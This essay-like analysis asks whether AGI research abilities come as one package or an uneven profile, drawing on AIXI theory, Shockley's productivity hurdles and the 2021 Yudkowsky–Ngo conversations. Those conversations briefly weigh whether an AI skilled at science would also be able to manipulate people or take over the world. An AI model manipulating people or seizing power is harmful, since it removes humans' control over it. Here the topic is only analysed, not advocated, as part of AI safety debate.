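Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is subjective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. Their results concern specially built machines, which they call unnatural, so the results don't imply that sensible weights give different answers in everyday comparisons. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then the result depends on the choice of standard.

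The frightened AIXI also shows that good predictions don't logically guarantee a good choice of experiments. While following its policy, it learns to predict how well that policy will turn out, but it may never learn what other actions would have done. It would forecast the results of its usual experiments well and never try a better one. This AIXI is a theoretical model with rigged beliefs, so it is weak evidence about machines that people might build.

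Leike and Hutter also prove, without using any weights, that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But for any two policies that act differently at some point, there is an environment that from that point on rewards one of them for ever and gives the other nothing. Taken literally, this means that no design is best at every problem, and even a very stupid design is best at some. Research involves far fewer problems, and one system may well beat another on all of them.

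### Whether minds fit on one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) propose a nonlinear model, in which general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and any reduction of it to a single quantity is arbitrary. For example, someone could list the kinds of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible choice of weights would give a very different number. They reject the common view, which they call the linear model, that AI progresses from narrow systems to AGI, at about the human level, and then to superintelligence.

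They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within one area, it might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" system, which falls short of ordinary people at some things and far exceeds them at others. Schneider was thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were too versatile to count as narrow. To match the human profile exactly, these chatbots would have had to lose some abilities as well as gain others.

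If AI develops in this way, machines may never go through a broadly humanlike period. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress along a scale to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark but they needn't all take the same path. They also doubt that intelligence has a well-defined summit. A system could still become better than people at most parts of research without ever having the abilities of a typical scientist.

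They also think that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. Their evidence includes "adversarial" images, which look normal to people but cause image classifiers to give absurd labels. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This is good evidence that different architectures make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that people will stay ahead anywhere, since chess programs work very differently from grandmasters and beat all of them.

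The arbitrary choice of weights also matters only for some comparisons. The theorem prover described earlier scores 10 for proving and 1 for choosing problems, while the balanced system scores 5.5 for both. If proving has weight *w* and choosing problems has weight 1 − *w*, the prover's overall score is 1 + 9*w*. It beats the balanced system only when *w* is more than a half, so the winner depends on the weights. A system that scores 10 for proving and 6 for choosing problems would beat the balanced one under any weights.

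*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. A commenter replied that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. This objection is fair against claims about intelligence in general, but it has less force for research, where one can at least compare systems at choosing questions, proving, building and testing, though the list may be incomplete.

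A scale can also be useful without being exact. Measured inflation depends on which goods statisticians count, and no selection is uniquely correct, but when nearly every price doubles, all reasonable selections show high inflation. Legg and Hutter similarly note that IQ tests predict academic performance even though psychologists disagree about what they measure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an AI can be radically non-human and still be comparable with people in planning, learning or scientific ability.

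How often the weights matter depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose two systems compete at ten tasks and each task is an independent coin toss. The chance that one of them wins all ten is then 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If a system that is better at one task is usually better at the others, one system will often win all ten, and almost any weights will give the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise that a single number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. We can't deduce from the nonlinear model whether AI models have a general factor, so we have to measure it.

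### Trade-offs and resources

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gives a different reason to expect uneven minds. Engineers can't optimise a design in every respect, so he thinks a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, an earlier post on Kelly's blog The Technium, assumes the same principle even for very powerful minds. He predicts that machines will surpass us in many dimensions, but that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do.

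Hoel turns this into a general "No Free Lunch principle". He accepts that the theorem ignores how likely different problems are, so he doesn't rely on it directly and argues mainly from biology. No single organism, he says, could resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He also cites work by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a full selection of computer games. That evidence dates from 2017, and in a later note on The Intrinsic Perspective Hoel acknowledges that single agents now do very well at several tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

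Hoel's superorganism would have to beat the best specialist in every environment. Kelly and Hoel may be right that no mind can do this, but that doesn't rule out a machine that only has to be better than people at all of research.

Suppose a mind has 10 units of resources to divide between two tasks, and its ability at each task equals the units it spends on it. The possible profiles include (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), and none of these is better than another at both tasks. A mind with 30 units could have the profile (15, 15) and beat all three at both. It would still lose to a 30-unit specialist at the specialist's own task, as Kelly says, but not to any specialist with 10 units.

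*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that machines could have such an advantage. Human brains have to run on little energy, shed heat and fit through the birth canal. Their neurons are already almost as small as they can be before random misfiring becomes a problem. Evolution shaped brains for social life as well as for accurate reasoning, so a machine could give up abilities that research doesn't need. It might also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, whereas a person whose good memory interferes with creativity can't temporarily weaken that memory. A machine that could move its 10 units freely could reach 10 on each task, though at different times. This may be enough for research, where one can often propose an idea and check it later.

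Kelly asks why we assume that the limits of intelligence are far above us, and whether humans might already be near the maximum. Humans might be near it for some abilities, but he gives no evidence that they are. A reader of Hoel's essay compared intelligence to speed, pointing out that nothing can travel faster than light, but machines well below that limit can still be extremely fast by human standards.

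More resources help with a task only if they are the kind that limits it. Kelly points out that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. In the example with two tasks, suppose one is limited by computing and the other by laboratory time. Tripling the computing would take a balanced system from (5, 5) to (15, 5). The system would be at least as good at both tasks as a person with the profile (5, 5), but its profile would be far more uneven.

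## What research ability is made of and how a design could be unusual at part of it

Whether an AGI with uneven abilities would be a good researcher depends on how those abilities combine. If their contributions add, a great strength can make up for a bad weakness, but if they multiply, one very weak ability can ruin the result even when the others are strong.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, argued in 1957 that the components of research ability multiply. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, explains his reasoning. Shockley collected figures on papers and patents from his own laboratory, other national laboratories and university departments, and found that most researchers produced little while a few produced a great deal. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968)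 describes a typical case, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of the total.

Shockley suggested that every paper has to clear a series of hurdles, and that each hurdle tests a different ability:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing well enough
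6. making good use of criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

If *p*₁ is the researcher's chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at all eight produces about 26 times (1.5⁸) the average output. This would explain why output varies so much more than any single talent seems to. In *Giftedness and genius*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen similarly describes exceptional achievement as a product of several traits that each follow a bell curve.

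The second hurdle covers most of what people usually call research, including proving, building and testing. One commenter on the blog post noted that it has more sub-steps than the others, such as getting funding, setting up the experiment and analysing the data, and that a researcher could score zero on any of them. The last two hurdles need little cleverness. The ecologist concludes that a quarter of being a productive scientist is handling rejection well, and a machine might be very good at this without being any smarter than us. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that an AGI might not need boredom built into it at all.

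The evidence for the model is fairly weak, because other processes would produce the same lopsided output. Several commenters preferred to explain it by the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money and students, which bring more success. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, a few scientists will have enormous totals even if scientific ability varies much less. The number of papers is also a poor guide to their importance. The model is still a useful way to think about how abilities combine, but Shockley's data don't prove that they combine in this way.

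Its factors also cannot exceed 1, because each is a chance of success. If people cleared each of the eight hurdles 80 per cent of the time, a machine that never failed would publish about 6 times as many papers (1.25⁸) from the same number of attempts. If people cleared each hurdle half the time, the machine would publish 256 times as many (2⁸). On this reading, a machine can be far better than people only at steps where people often fail, and any further advantage has to come from making more attempts.

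### When one ability is missing

The theorem prover described at the beginning has the same average score as the balanced system. But if output is proportional to the product of the scores for proving and choosing problems, the prover gets 10 × 1 = 10 and the balanced system gets 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25, so the balanced system produces about three times as much.

The difference can be much larger with eight factors. In the following table, a typical human researcher has a level of 1 at everything.

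| Researcher | Seven of the factors | The eighth factor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven machine | 2 | 1/200 | 0.64 |
| Uneven machine, with a person doing the eighth step | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| Stronger uneven machine | 3 | 1/200 | about 11 |

The uneven machine is twice as good as a person at seven of the eight abilities but only 1/200 as good at the eighth, so it produces 0.64 times as much as a person (2⁷ ÷ 200). If a person supplies the eighth ability, it produces 128 times as much as a person working alone. The stronger machine in the last row outperforms people even without their help, so strengths elsewhere can make up for a severe weakness, unless the weak factor is exactly zero.

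Human scientists already help each other in this way. A commenter on the blog post suggested using the hurdles to choose collaborators, so that someone who writes badly looks for a co-author who writes well. The ecologist advises individuals that being moderately good at everything beats being great at some things and terrible at others. This advice would apply less to a machine whose owners can hire people for the step it can't do.

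But the figure of 128 assumes that the helper can keep up. If the eighth step takes an ordinary researcher an eighth of their time, one person doing only that step can handle it for as many papers as eight researchers would write. The machine would then need sixteen helpers to reach 128. Output per helper would be eight times that of a researcher working alone, which is still very good but much less than 128 times.

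It also assumes that one can separate the missing step from the others. A machine could easily leave the choice of problem at the start of a project to a human partner. But another commenter proposed an extra hurdle between the third and fourth, which is noticing that a promising line of work won't succeed and dropping it. A mathematician makes this kind of judgement many times during one proof, often within seconds. A machine that lacked it would need a human partner to watch every step, and would have to wait for the partner to catch up.

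### Speed and copies

Making more attempts is the simplest way for a machine to outdo people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the components of a digital mind at ten million times the speed of neurons. Even a small speed advantage matters over time. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than a rival would gain more than a month of extra thinking every year.

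Fast components don't guarantee fast thought, though, because brains perform many operations at once. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, says the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons send at most about 200 signals per second. If each signal at a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs up to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A single processor doing two billion operations per second, one at a time, would need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to imitate one second of this activity. Real computers have many processors, but they still have to use some of their speed to imitate parallel work.

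This could make a machine's speed uneven. Yudkowsky suggests that routine thinking, which needs few parallel operations, might run orders of magnitude faster than the rest of the machine's thought. Such a system might work through a thousand pages of algebra in the time it takes to find one good analogy.

Extra processors also help only with the part of a task that one can divide among them. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

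1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90 per cent of a computation can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only 9.9 times faster. Similarly, if thinking takes 90 per cent of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, instant thought would make the project only ten times faster. Sotala adds that spare processors can still let a mind tackle a larger problem or examine it in more detail, even when they don't save time.

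A person needs two or three decades of growing up and education before doing productive work, while a digital mind can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run the copy. Yudkowsky also expects advanced AIs to pass on skills directly in their stored form, so an AI that learned a skill would not have to teach it to the others. In the model above, a thousand copies of the uneven machine would produce as many papers as 640 people, but copies of a machine with a factor of zero would produce none.

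Identical copies also have the same blind spots. A group of human scientists often does better than its best member because people know different things and approach problems differently. *Superintelligence 5* responds that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times, which is true if the system is capable of varied approaches.

It is also unclear how many discoveries the extra workers would make. Phil Goetz, in a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, says he used four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He hadn't put the analysis online, so it is hard to check. He blames the way science is organised, since scientists can't read or even know about most of what their colleagues produce. Others who replied thought the easy discoveries had already been made. One of them, a graphene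 researcher, said the early Nobel-winning work involved putting graphene on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking perfect sheets of graphene and boron nitride without letting the graphene layers touch, then destroying the surface they were sitting on. If the easy discoveries are gone, even a million copies of a brilliant physicist would be left with the harder ones. If organisation is the obstacle, minds that can share what they know directly may have a big advantage over us.

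### Larger memories and new senses

Speed and copying mostly multiply whatever abilities a system already has. Other features would change the profile itself.

Bensinger's main example is working memory, the information a mind can hold and use at once. He thinks a machine could hold thousands of complex mathematical structures at once and perform complicated operations on them. The benefit comes from comparing the structures. Someone who can think about four together can compare 6 pairs, while a machine that can think about a thousand can compare 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500. Bensinger suggests that some insights might occur only to a mind that directly sees the connections between hundreds or thousands of structures. Sotala describes a possible mechanism, in which extra parallel processing lets a mind follow more trains of thought and consider more when it makes a decision.

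Most of those half a million pairs would probably be dull. If one in ten thousand were interesting, the system would have about fifty good ideas, but it would still need to recognise them. So a larger memory would help a system form hypotheses, but it would also make a lack of judgement a greater handicap.

Yudkowsky's best-known suggestion is giving a machine a sense for computer code. People see objects and hear sounds without effort, but programmers have to work out what code does by abstract reasoning, with help from compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions). He takes the fragility of ordinary software as a sign that people are badly suited to this work. With a sense for code, he argues, a machine might program better than people even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

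Sotala compares such a sense, a "codic cortex", to vision. Vision picks out what stays the same as the light changes, so a blue object looks blue under both yellow and red lamps. A codic cortex would pick out what stays the same when a program is written in different ways. In the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. One program finds a number in the sequence by running itself on the two earlier positions. Another starts at the beginning and keeps adding until it reaches the right position. The two programs look quite different on the page, but a machine with a codic cortex would perceive them as the same piece of code, just as we see the object as blue under either lamp.

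No such sense could be perfect, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two always produce the same results. A sense for code would have to rely on patterns common in real programs, so unusual programs might fool it as optical illusions fool us.

Perhaps people could acquire a sense like this too. A commenter on a draft of Sotala's paper, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, mentioned belts that let the wearer feel where north is, and devices that send information through the tongue. The commenter thought code would be much harder, because a flat image on a screen is already about the most direct way we can present it. But with a simulated brain, one could feed the binary digits straight into a suitable group of neurons and let the network adapt.

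Bostrom's idea of "quality superintelligence" is broader still, and covers minds that can do intellectual work people can't do in practice. He compares the difference to that between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. Our visual system interprets a crowded room in an instant, and a digital mind might have equally powerful machinery for subjects we have to reason through slowly. For example, a chemist with such machinery might see at a glance how two molecules will react.

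Sotala argues that such machinery could work well because a general method has to search an enormous range of possible solutions, while a specialised one can use the regularities of its subject to ignore most of them. He thinks a mind able to design new modules for itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equally powerful hardware. But somebody, or the machine itself, has to find those regularities first. It is fairly clear what a sense for code should treat as the same, but much less clear what a sense for important theorems should look for, since mathematicians can often recognise importance without being able to define it.

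A patient person could in principle do anything these machines can do by working through their programs with pencil and paper, but in practice people are too slow to have this kind of talent. At one step per second, a person would need 63 years to do what a processor running at two billion steps per second does in one second.

### Brains that evolved for other work

The main reason to expect better designs to exist is that human brains did not evolve to do science. Bensinger suggests that the most relevant ability our ancestors needed was something like telling four objects from five at a glance. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that evolved for such purposes were also close to the best possible brain for physics. He adds that people have many biases, and that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. Engineers, however, can design a system specifically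 for mathematics.

This argument supports the claim that better designs exist much more strongly than the number of possible minds does, because it gives a reason why the human design should fall short. But it doesn't show how much better the alternatives are, and it is stronger for some abilities than for others. Research also depends on seeing, handling objects and working out what caused what, and our ancestors needed all of these. Yudkowsky accepts that, at the simpler levels of the brain's organisation, evolution has probably put in far more design work than a team of programmers could. The argument therefore suggests that machines will have their largest advantages in work such as long calculations, formal proofs and code. It gives much less reason to expect them to be better at perceptual tasks, such as noticing that a piece of equipment sounds wrong.

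One objection is that people don't do science with their brains alone. Poor mental arithmetic hardly matters to a physicist with a calculator. Notebooks extend our memory, and compilers save us from writing in binary. Blind trials and peer review exist partly to correct for biases. In a sense there has been selection for science after all, because scientists keep the methods that work and drop many that don't. A fair comparison would pit a machine against a person who has these tools and methods, and some of the human weaknesses on Bensinger's list would then disappear.

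But tools make up for a weakness only where people can hand over a separate task, and the same condition limits how much a human helper can do for an uneven machine. A calculator can multiply two numbers, but a person has to notice that they should be multiplied. A mathematician with a library of ten thousand theorems still has to think of looking up the right two. If Bensinger is right that some insights require seeing all the connections at once, notebooks won't produce them. He gives no example, though, and a person would have difficulty providing one. The fragility of software is better evidence that tools have limits, because programmers have had compilers for decades and still make a lot of mistakes. Machines can also use all the same tools, so the tools reduce our disadvantage without reversing it.

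### How a capable design could be weak

An engineer who leaves out the parts of a mind that seem irrelevant to research might leave out something research needs. Yudkowsky's example is the part of the brain that recognises faces. Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that this part also helps us become experts at telling apart other things that look alike. A machine built to study crystals without this part or a replacement might do well at everything except comparing crystals. Yudkowsky warns designers to be anxious about simplifying the design of the human mind, even though evolution rarely finds the best design.

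The human ability to do philosophy is more puzzling. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) asks why we have it at all. He thinks we have made real progress in philosophy. For example, people began with no concept of probability, then analysed gambles, and eventually developed a general theory of how to update beliefs and choose actions. More recently, they have found reasons to think that even this theory is wrong or incomplete. It is hard to see how such an ability would have helped a forager survive.

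He argues that a highly intelligent mind could lack it. His example is an agent that chooses the action it expects to be best, starts with the kind of weighting described earlier, which favours short programs, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence. This agent's hypotheses are all programs, so it cannot conclude that the world is something no program could describe.

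Suppose the agent finds a box that solves the halting problem. No program can do this, so every program the agent considers to explain the box will eventually make a mistake, and the agent will keep replacing failed programs with new ones forever. A human scientist might eventually wonder whether the box is running a program at all. The agent could still predict nearly everything else very well.

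This is an existence claim about a mathematical ideal that nobody could build, so it has the same limitation as the frightened AIXI. An AGI that learned from human writing would probably have read that its own assumptions might be wrong. Still, the example shows that being excellent at learning within a framework doesn't logically guarantee the ability to question it.

Wei Dai offers three possible explanations of why humans can do philosophy. The ability may be almost universal among minds, with agents like the one above as odd exceptions, in which case an AGI will probably have it. Evolution may instead have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Whether an AGI has it would then depend on whether its builders happen to select for the same thing. Or the ability may be rare and we were lucky, in which case the first AGI may well be brilliant at science and hopeless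 at philosophy. Wei Dai doesn't know how to tell which explanation is right. "Almost universal" also has no definite meaning without a weighting over designs.

Being bad at philosophy is hard even to define. Wei Dai asks whether a mind that can't see a flaw in its assumptions is defective, or whether the flaw exists only from a human point of view. He suspects the mind is defective if the assumptions are about probability, but he finds ethics much less clear. Several readers questioned how much progress philosophers have made, and one doubted that any new field had split off from philosophy in the past 150 years. Others gave psychology and mathematical logic as examples, and pointed out that philosophy gets little credit because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they know how to study it.

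In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what we do with questions we have no established method for answering. By this description, researchers in other fields do some philosophy too. Mathematicians, for example, have an established method for checking a proof but none for deciding which of two unproved theorems would be more valuable. A machine that was bad at philosophy in this sense might also choose its research problems badly, especially in new fields where researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure.

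Weaknesses of this kind are hard to correct because it is hard to tell success from failure. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argues that we lack definitions of philosophy and wisdom precise enough to judge whether an attempt at either has succeeded. A proof-checking program can find a mistake in a formal proof within minutes, and a chemist may know within weeks whether a reaction works, but it may take decades to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Developers can therefore correct a machine's proofs millions of times before they can reliably judge one of its research programmes. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai by the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must for this reason fall dangerously behind its coding, mathematics and science.

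People can learn to judge which problems matter even though feedback is slow. A young mathematician can pick up this taste from a good supervisor, and a machine could similarly learn from records of which problems mathematicians chose and which results they later used. Its judgement might then come close to the human level while its proofs went far beyond it, because it could test the proofs itself but would have only human choices to learn judgement from.

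## Why research abilities might come as a package

A machine can far surpass people at proofs while staying near the human level at choosing problems only if the two abilities can develop separately. Yudkowsky and Bensinger, who also stress how wide the space of possible minds is, make some of the best arguments against separate development. They think many kinds of thinking share machinery, a "common core". On this view, a system that becomes very good at one kind of research will usually be good at others too, or will need only a small change to become so.

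Yudkowsky defended this view in written conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in September 2021. They were discussing how hard it would be to make an AGI safe, so they mostly asked whether an AI that was good at science would also be good at gaining power. The same reasoning applies to different abilities within research. If proving theorems uses some of the same mental machinery as outwitting people, it very probably also shares some with choosing which theorems to prove.

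### An AI that understands but does not act

Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", meaning less able and less inclined to pursue goals in it. He expected a system trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery that people use to act. For example, he thought an AI trained to prove theorems, with one part setting problems for another to solve, could become far better than any human at proofs without having any goals about the outside world.

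Ngo offered GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence, because it could do various reasoning tasks but was not very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns, and that this was very unlike how natural selection had built humans. He suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not be enough to produce a true AGI. Ngo agreed that the two processes were very different, but he thought this helped his case, because abilities that go together in humans may not go together in AIs trained in a different way from evolution.

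### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to driving. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is far from being able to drive blue ones. Steering and braking don't depend on the paint, so what the system learned from red cars will work for blue cars with little or no change, even if the developers never showed it a blue car. They could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability.

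This difference between lacking an ability and not using it matters for ability profiles. A theorem prover that never identifies which theorems are important may be unable to tell, or it may be able to judge this well but never have been asked to. A test would give it the same low score in either case, but in the second case a small change might be enough to make it a good judge.

The analogy works because everyone knows that a car's colour is irrelevant to driving it. It doesn't show that proving theorems and choosing which ones to prove are as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one. They might be more like driving a car and flying a plane, which have some things in common but need separate training.

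Yudkowsky's evidence that different cognitive tasks are similar comes mainly from humans. The brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people can design cars. He argued that mathematicians reuse reasoning that our ancestors applied to chipping flint handaxes and dealing with one another. He therefore found it plausible that an AI able to prove theorems with this kind of reasoning could also learn to make handaxes and manipulate people. He claimed that people who don't know what these tasks have in common will predictably overestimate how separate they are.

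His description of the common element is fairly abstract. Many problems consist of searching for actions that lead to a high-scoring result. A cat looks for movements that will catch the mouse, a chemist looks for a reaction that gives a high yield, and a mathematician looks for steps that lead to a proof. A mind with a good general method of search could use it for all of these. But each task also requires specific knowledge, such as how mice move or which molecules react, and it is unclear from his description how much the general method contributes.

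### How much a shallow prover could do

Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might be able to prove a major mathematical conjecture without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He imagined aliens who would give us a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. In that case, he said, it would be reasonable to try building a "shallow" mind that practised against itself and memorised an enormous number of fairly simple patterns that occur in proofs. A huge memory and very long searches might make up for its less abstract understanding. He wasn't sure that this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

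Even Yudkowsky thought that a machine might prove a theorem beyond human reach without having the common core. Ngo imagined a more ambitious system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands nothing else, or only a few other sciences. Yudkowsky's concession did not cover this system, because he expected deep understanding to bring other abilities with it.

They agreed that a rough way to recognise shallow understanding is to give the system a problem slightly different from those in its training data and see whether it fails. For example, a shallow system might be able to multiply 27 by 18 but not find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already weakened this example by showing that the two abilities were very close together.

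Ngo thought mathematics was mostly pattern recognition, at least compared with being a chief executive, which requires long-term memory, motivation and staying on course for years. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones. A prover that recognised patterns as GPT-3 does would still need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. But this outer program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore thought a non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems could plausibly be much easier to build than other kinds of powerful AI.

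If Yudkowsky is right about smaller theorems, a superb prover must have some sense of importance, because its search would take far too long if it couldn't judge which intermediate results are worth proving. But it can judge them by whether they bring it closer to proving its target theorem. A mathematician choosing what to work on next has no such target, so a prover could be excellent at picking useful steps and still be unable to tell which theorems are worth proving in the first place.

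Yudkowsky expected science to be much harder than theorem proving to do without the common core, for three reasons:

- A computer can check a formal proof, but people usually have to understand and judge a scientific result.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world.
- A scientist often has to design experiments, which means planning and searching for a set-up whose outcome will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

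Ngo answered that dealing with the real world is a matter of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from pure mathematics, while a person running around in a body is at the other extreme. He thought that the "sensory experience" of an AI reading a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would be very different from that of an AI controlling a body. Yudkowsky accepted that analysing data the AI did not help collect was a real step down from active science, but he thought training might still produce an AI able to do active science if that were a simple way to solve the problems it was given.

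He did not accept that an AI would be much more limited if it needed to influence the world only a little, because, he said, it would still need the machinery to have any such influence. For people in the sixteenth century, making a single mRNA vaccine would have been almost as hard as making a hundred million, because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first. Similarly, an AI that designs one good experiment may already have most of what it needs to design a thousand.

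On Yudkowsky's account, some parts of research are more closely tied together than others. A machine that is brilliant only at formal proofs is fairly plausible, and one that only analyses other people's data is somewhat less plausible. A machine that designs excellent experiments but is poor at forming hypotheses or planning would be much more surprising, because designing a good experiment uses both.

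### What follows from brains that did not evolve for science

Ngo's main reply was that evolution has done very little to make human brains good at science. Bensinger uses the same fact to argue that machines could be much better at science than we are, but Ngo used it to compare two kinds of ability. Evolution selected strongly for the skills people use to gain power over one another and almost not at all for science directly, so human performance is a high standard for the former and a low one for the latter. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world.

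Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far one could push the scientific ability without getting the other. Human evolution supports his caution. If brains can do science despite almost no selection for it, the ability must have come along with something else. Yudkowsky said that our ancestors had more children because they made handaxes and schemed against their rivals, and that the genes that helped with those tasks also help us build nuclear power stations.

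The same fact therefore supports both of them. It suggests that human brains are far from the best design for science, but that general machinery can still be good enough to do it. We can't infer from it whether a machine trained directly on science would acquire that general machinery or something more specialised.

Ngo gave a reason to expect AGI to be more specialised than humans. Our genes carry so little of what our parents knew that each person has to learn it again, which he called a "genomic bottleneck". He argued that we would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks if it had been less tight. A neural network doesn't have this bottleneck, because developers can copy everything it has learned. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck was a valid reason why humans generalise so well.

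Ngo also proposed a way to judge whether training would add an ability that nobody asked for. Suppose developers train an AI to design microscopic machines. If learning to understand people would earn it almost no more reward than becoming a better engineer, training gives it little reason to study people. Yudkowsky objected that this test would have given the wrong answer for humans, since evolution never rewarded nuclear engineering and humans learned to do it anyway. Ngo answered that humans were a special case because of the bottleneck.

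They disagreed in a similar way about long projects. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the results, but it might forget what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Its research abilities would then be very uneven.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, its developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little, though it would not surprise Yudkowsky. The step from a day to a month is about thirtyfold, so it falls in the range where their expectations differed. Keeping track of a longer text is also easier than keeping track of a project,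 so the example is only weak evidence that long-term planning would come without training.

### Deep steps and narrow tools

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo thought that instincts and rules of thumb specific to a subject can make someone much better at it. If evolution had selected for features specific to football, art or music, it could have produced people who easily beat the mathematician John von Neumann at them, without being any more intelligent in general. The same might be true of science.

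Yudkowsky thought that science contains some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and occasionally a very deep one, and that it doesn't work unless all the pieces are there. This is similar to Shockley's hurdles. His examples of deep steps were abandoning the assumptions behind one's earlier answers, finding a new way to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He thought a system that lacked these could still produce a lot of work, but not much real science.

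He applied this to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ngo suggested that it did only a small part of the work needed to invent a new technology at the molecular scale, because it could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that AlphaFold lacked the machinery for inventing or using such concepts. Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to keep finding clever ways to get more work out of narrow systems. If one system lacked enough simulated data, for example, they might train another to help supply it. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail where there was too little real data to train the second system.

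Ngo also used one of Yudkowsky's own ideas against him. Yudkowsky had long argued that a "village idiot" and Einstein have nearly the same brain. Ngo expected narrow AIs to become better at research than the village idiot before anyone built an AGI. It would then be a strange coincidence if they got stuck in the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein.

Yudkowsky replied that narrow AIs would probably get stuck below the village idiot. The disagreement is fairly concrete, but they had trouble agreeing on a test. Ngo suggested comparing GPT-3 with people who had studied an economics textbook for a month. Yudkowsky thought answering questions by rearranging sentences was about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic, or less. He would have been more impressed by good arguments that no economist had made before, but Ngo pointed out that many economics professors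 may never have made one.

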